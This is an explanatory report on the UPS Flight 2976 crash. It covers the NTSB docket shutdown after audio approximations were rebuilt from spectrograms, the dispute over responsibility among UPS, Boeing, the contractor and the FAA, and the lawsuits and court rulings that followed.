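The NTSB took its entire docket system offline on Thursday, May 21, the day after the hearing ended, as Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System*. In *Docket Status*, the notice that replaced the files, the agency explained that people had rebuilt "approximations" of cockpit audio from sound spectrum images, which it had released in several investigations, including that of Flight 2976.

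The NTSB had published similar material for years, and any older file with a spectrogram might have had the same weakness, so closing one docket would not have been enough. The spokesperson said the agency was checking that nothing else in the system could compromise anyone's privacy.

Still, the closure cut off researchers, lawyers and families from thousands of files, most of which presumably contained no cockpit sound. It left reporters with two days to read more than 2,000 pages on Flight 2976, and the hearing took up much of that time. The rush may be one reason press accounts of the earlier bearing failures disagree on so many details.

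The NTSB could do less about the clips already in circulation, but it urged X, Reddit and other platforms to remove them. Section 1114(c) restricts what the Board may disclose. It does not mention private individuals who post an approximation, although other laws might apply to them.

It is also uncertain whether the NTSB broke the law by publishing the images. The ban covers any part of a recording, and one could argue that a picture detailed enough to yield recognisable speech is a part of it in another form. But the statute does not mention pictures of sound, and the agency did not intend to release speech. In 2018 Congress required the NTSB to protect anything that readily identifies a person before publishing a still from a cockpit video recorder, but it added no such rule for spectrograms.

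### Neither fabricated nor official

Some coverage described the clips as fakes. Flying used the word "fabricated" in its headline and wrote in a photo caption that people used AI to "animate the crash transcripts". Both descriptions suggest an invented voice reading a script. The article's text correctly describes the audio as reconstructed from the published images.

*AI Has Found a New Way Into Aviation Crash Investigations* (Smits, 2026) is not a reliable account of the episode. It explains that the clips were not fabricated from scratch, then calls them fabricated several times. It also says the clips spread in the days after the crash, although the images did not become public until six months later, and it treats the preliminary report as still to come.

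The clips were software's estimate of the cockpit recording, not the recording itself, and the NTSB released no audio. The software used measurements of the real recording, so the clips could contain the pilots' actual words and timing, but with errors that nobody outside the investigation can measure. Someone could also have edited a clip before posting it. Homendy called the posts "manipulated", which is a fair warning about any particular copy, but it could give the impression that they had no connection with the recording.

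The official transcript is much better evidence about the accident than the reconstruction, because specialists made it from the original audio. Manley thought the pilots sounded calmer, and therefore more professional, in the reconstruction than they had seemed in the transcript. He may be right, but the reconstruction is an estimate full of echoes, so it is poor evidence of anybody's state of mind. He also said he regretted speculating in public and could have told the NTSB privately.

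### When the docket came back

The NTSB restored the files in stages. By May 30, nine days after the closure, spokesman Peter Knudson had told NPR that most dockets were available again, including the one for Flight 2976, and that 41 others were still under review. The day the Flight 2976 docket returned is not public.

The NTSB has not published a list of what it removed or altered. The spectrograms were probably among the material affected. Their loss would have little effect on determining the cause, since the study had not identified the ringing, but withholding them makes it harder for outside experts to suggest a source. The agency may be able to publish an image limited to frequencies close to the ringing, which is at about 6,350 hertz. Most of the energy in speech lies below about 4,000 hertz, so the image could show the ringing with very little speech. Knudson said only that the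 agency had evaluated "additional safeguards".

The docket was in ordinary use again by July 1, when the NTSB posted the parties' submissions.

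## How do the companies, the regulator and the victims' lawyers assign responsibility?

UPS blames Boeing for telling airlines that a broken bearing would not endanger a flight. Boeing replies that airlines are responsible for maintaining their own airplanes. ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, the contractor that worked on UPS's MD-11s, says its mechanics did the checks UPS ordered. Lawyers for the victims blame all three companies, and most of them have also sued the engine maker, General Electric. No court is known to have decided who was at fault.

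The companies argued their positions in submissions that the NTSB posted on July 1, 2026. News reports describe filings from UPS, Boeing, the contractor and the FAA, but none from the Independent Pilots Association or the Teamsters. The Teamsters represent UPS's mechanics, so a filing from them might have shown how the people who signed the task cards understood the job.

### What nobody disputes

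Boeing and the FAA both accept that they misjudged the risk. The parties also agree that Boeing added a check for a displaced bearing race to the maintenance manual, and that UPS reviewed Boeing's letters and did not change its maintenance program.

Fox Business reported that Boeing told the NTSB it has changed its continued operational safety process, in addition to the new bearing and inspections. American courts generally do not let a jury treat later safety changes like these as proof of earlier negligence, because that would give companies a reason to leave dangerous products unrepaired.

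The main dispute is whether UPS was entitled to rely on Boeing's mistaken judgment.

### UPS's case

UPS says it followed every maintenance program that Boeing and the FAA required. It argues that Boeing would have added the check to its maintenance planning document if airlines had needed to do more. It also blames Boeing's safety process for failing to recognise that the damaged bearings and the damage to the structure around them were a threat to flight.

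The best support for this argument is that Boeing knew about the damaged lugs and left them out of both letters. A manufacturer receives reports from many airlines, while each airline mostly sees its own airplanes.

However, Boeing had also written that changes to the bearing inspection were warranted, and a bearing race had already broken on one of UPS's airplanes. Federal rules make an airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its fleet, even when it hires another company to do the maintenance, and require it to monitor whether its maintenance program is effective. UPS kept that responsibility even though it could reasonably use Boeing's engineering advice.

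According to Fox Business, UPS also said that N259UP's maintenance records showed no sign of a displaced race and that hearing testimony had established that a bearing can fail without visibly moving. This argument would make the missing check less important.

The point about the testimony is good, because a mechanic looking for a protruding race cannot find one that has broken but stayed in place. The records are much weaker evidence, because mechanics checking for corrosion could easily have failed to record a displaced race.

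### Boeing's case

Boeing defends its 2008 review and says it also recommended better inspections of the bearing and added a procedure to detect movement. It describes its manuals and planning documents as recommendations that operators use to write their own programs, in coordination with regulators.

That is broadly how airline maintenance works, so Boeing has a fair reply to UPS. An airline that has been warned about a part and given a simple way to check it can do so without an order.

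An airline must choose which of many recommendations to adopt, and it depends on the manufacturer to explain how serious the problem behind each one is. Boeing told operators that this failure would not endanger a flight. Aviation Week captioned a photograph of the broken lugs as evidence "proving Boeing's analysis wrong".

In January 2026, months before the submissions, former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the 2011 letter raised questions about whether Boeing had described the problem seriously enough and what UPS had done with the information.

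The plaintiffs' lawyers go further. Clifford Law Offices' press release *Second Day of NTSB Hearing Reveals Boeing Agrees There Were Certification* (2026) says that Boeing staff admitted the bearing should have been a principal structural element from the start. It also suggests that the cost of recertifying the part could have been a factor in Boeing's inaction, but gives no evidence for that motive. The published testimony shows that Boeing made a bad engineering judgment and kept poor records, but not that it knowingly accepted the danger to save money.

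### The contractor's case

Chris Hentz, vice president of ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, defended the company by telling the NTSB that UPS required mechanics to check only for corrosion. Federal rules give this defence considerable support, because a repair station working for an airline must follow that airline's maintenance program rather than redesign the inspections itself.

The victims' lawyers say the contractor still should have noticed that something was wrong. If the race was visibly out of place when its mechanics greased the bearing in October 2025, the lack of an instruction to look for it would not fully excuse a mechanic who saw it and said nothing. The claim against the contractor therefore depends heavily on the joint's condition at that time, which nobody has established.

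### The FAA's position

The FAA repeated in its submission that it was supporting the NTSB's investigation. Its defence is still the one its witnesses gave at the hearing, that they had relied on Boeing. Homendy replied that they should have asked for more.

None of the main lawsuits is reported to name the FAA. People can sue the federal government for negligence, but not over decisions that the law leaves to an agency's judgment. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that exception to the FAA's certification of aircraft. The agency's absence from the lawsuits is therefore weak evidence of whether it made mistakes.

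### Guzzetti's view of the four organisations

After reading the submissions, Guzzetti told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the contractor had all contributed to the crash "to some degree", and that the NTSB now had to apportion the responsibility.

He has investigated crashes for both the NTSB and the FAA and was not speaking for any of the four, so his opinion deserves more weight than theirs, but it does not make them equally responsible. Boeing had the most information about the earlier failures, and UPS could have added the check on its own authority. The FAA could have asked harder questions and ordered inspections. The contractor had the airplane in its hangar but the least power to change what its mechanics looked for.

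### Who has sued whom

The first lawsuit came three days after the crash. The table lists the main groups of cases. The contractor appears in court papers as VT San Antonio Aerospace.

| Filed | Plaintiffs | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2025 | A man who said he had inhaled smoke, and a business owner | UPS, Boeing, GE |
| December 3, 2025 | Families of Angela Anderson and Trinadette Chavez | UPS, Boeing, GE, the contractor |
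| January 2026 | Family of Alain Rodriguez Colina | UPS, Boeing, GE, the contractor |
| February 2026 | Widow of relief officer Dana Diamond | Boeing, GE, the contractor |
| May 2026 (15 lawsuits) | More than 100 people, and several businesses | UPS, Boeing, GE, the contractor, Allianz insurance companies, Captain Wartenberg's estate |
| July 2026 | Family of Matthew Sweets | UPS, Boeing, GE, the contractor |

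The plaintiffs in the first row sued in federal court, while the families in the December cases, the first over deaths from the crash, sued in Jefferson Circuit Court, the state court in Louisville. Fortune (2025) reported that Anderson, 45, had been shopping at a business near the airport and that Chavez, 37, worked at Grade A Auto Parts. Their families allege that the companies knew or should have known the airplane was unsafe and that the contractor failed to inspect it adequately, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS Hit With Wrongful Death Suits Over Kentucky Cargo Jet Crash* (2025).

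Diamond's widow makes similar claims, including that the contractor failed "to detect an unsafe condition in its inspection of the aircraft" (ArcaMax). She did not sue UPS (FLYING, *Widow of Pilot Killed in UPS Crash Sues Boeing, GE*), probably because workers' compensation law normally prevents an employee's family from suing the employer over an accident at work.

The plaintiffs in the 15 lawsuits filed in May include survivors, bereaved relatives and owners of damaged businesses. They allege that the airplane was faulty and took off even though the risks were known, Good Morning America reported. Their lawyers said they sued after settlement talks failed.

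The claims against General Electric have the least support in the published evidence. GE made the engines, and nothing published suggests that a defect in them contributed to the crash.

*Attorneys for Airline Crash Victims' Families Frustrated With Boeing, UPS, ST Engineering* (2026), a press release from the victims' lawyers published by the Portland Tribune, quotes Sam Aguiar as saying that every company "had a chance to stop this" and accuses the companies of a "culture of concealment". But the gap in Boeing's letters could have arisen because an engineer failed to connect two reports or because one hid them. The lawyers would need internal messages or testimony to show that anyone hid the reports deliberately.

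### State court or federal court?

UPS tried to move the Chavez case to federal court. Federal judges can hear a claim under state law if no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant. For this purpose, a company is a citizen of the state where it is incorporated and of the state where it has its principal place of business. The Supreme Court has defined that place as the "nerve center" from which senior officers direct the company.

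Chavez lived in Louisville, so the case depended on whether the airline was a Kentucky company. The complaint, published by Clifford Law Offices (2025), describes UPS as two companies, both incorporated in Delaware, with the parent headquartered in Atlanta and the airline in Louisville.

UPS argued that the airline's nerve center was also in Atlanta. Aguiar called the location of the parent's chief executive "immaterial", according to WDRB. He pointed to the airline's offices in Louisville and to Worldport, which employs about 20,000 people.

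Under the Supreme Court's test, the location of a company's officers can settle where it has its principal place of business, but the size of its workforce does not. U.S. District Judge David Hale found that six of the airline's top officers, including its president, work in Louisville, according to Z93 Country's *Federal judge returns UPS lawsuit to Kentucky courts* (2026). On July 24, 2026, he ruled that UPS had "failed to show that its principal place of business is not Kentucky" and sent the case back to Jefferson Circuit Court, according to WDRB's *Federal judge rules wrongful death lawsuit tied to Louisville UPS crash belongs*.

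The choice of court could affect the outcome because a federal civil jury normally has to be unanimous, while nine of twelve jurors can return a verdict in a Kentucky circuit court. Hale's ruling addressed where to hear the case, not whether UPS was negligent.

### The claim against the captain's estate

The lawsuits filed in May 2026 may have been the first over this crash to name a crew member's estate. FLYING's *New Lawsuits Target UPS, Boeing, Late Pilot’s Estate Over Fatal Louisville Crash* lists Captain Richard Wartenberg's estate as a defendant alongside the companies. The estate reportedly stopped being a defendant in October 2026.

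The published evidence gives little support for a claim against him, because the first sign of trouble came after V1 and a preflight walkaround would probably not have revealed the damage.

Jurisdiction may be part of the explanation. Wartenberg was from northern Kentucky, and an estate has the same state citizenship as the person who died. Naming a Kentucky defendant would have made it harder for the companies to move the cases to federal court. After Hale's ruling in July, the plaintiffs had less need for a Kentucky defendant. This is only an inference from the timing, and the lawyers may have had other reasons.

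### Documents and settlements

More than 20 lawyers met in court on October 19, 2026, to discuss combining the cases. Combining them would spare the companies from producing the same records and witnesses for each family.

A Louisville judge has since ordered Boeing and other defendants to give the plaintiffs documents that the defendants had provided to federal investigators, according to Focal News' *Judge Orders Boeing and Other Defendants to Release Withheld Documents* (2026). Focal News is a small local outlet, and larger news organisations do not appear to have reported the order. If its account is right, the plaintiffs may see Boeing records that the NTSB never put in the public docket.

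No settlement had become public by early December 2026, although companies often settle such claims confidentially. In August 2026 Clear Path Insurance joined the Chavez family's lawsuit to recover benefits it had paid them, according to WDRB's *Insurer joins Louisville UPS crash lawsuit to recover benefits*. These were probably workers' compensation benefits, because Chavez died at her workplace. An insurer that has paid such benefits can usually seek the money from whoever caused the death. Clear Path was making a claim against the defendants, so its payment to the family was not a settlement.

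### Why a verdict and a probable cause can differ

The NTSB looks for the cause of the accident, while a jury has to decide whether each defendant broke a legal duty to the victims, whether that breach caused their losses, and how much money would compensate them.

The Board and a jury can assign responsibility differently even when they agree on the facts. If the Board finds that a check for displaced races would probably have revealed the damage, it could list UPS's failure to adopt the check as a contributing factor. A jury could accept the same finding and still clear UPS if it thought a reasonably careful airline would have trusted Boeing's letters.

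Motive also matters more in court than in an NTSB investigation. The NTSB can recommend a better reporting system whether Boeing's engineers were careless or merely mistaken, but a Kentucky jury can add punitive damages for gross negligence. This is one reason the plaintiffs' lawyers talk about companies putting profits ahead of people.

Guzzetti's remark about apportioning responsibility fits a jury's work better than the NTSB's. The Board names a probable cause and contributing factors but does not divide the blame. A Kentucky jury assigns each party at fault a percentage of the blame, and each defendant generally pays only its own share. A jury in Jefferson Circuit Court is unlikely to assign the FAA a percentage, because negligence claims against the federal government belong in federal court. The NTSB, however, can criticise the FAA as freely as it can criticise Boeing or UPS.
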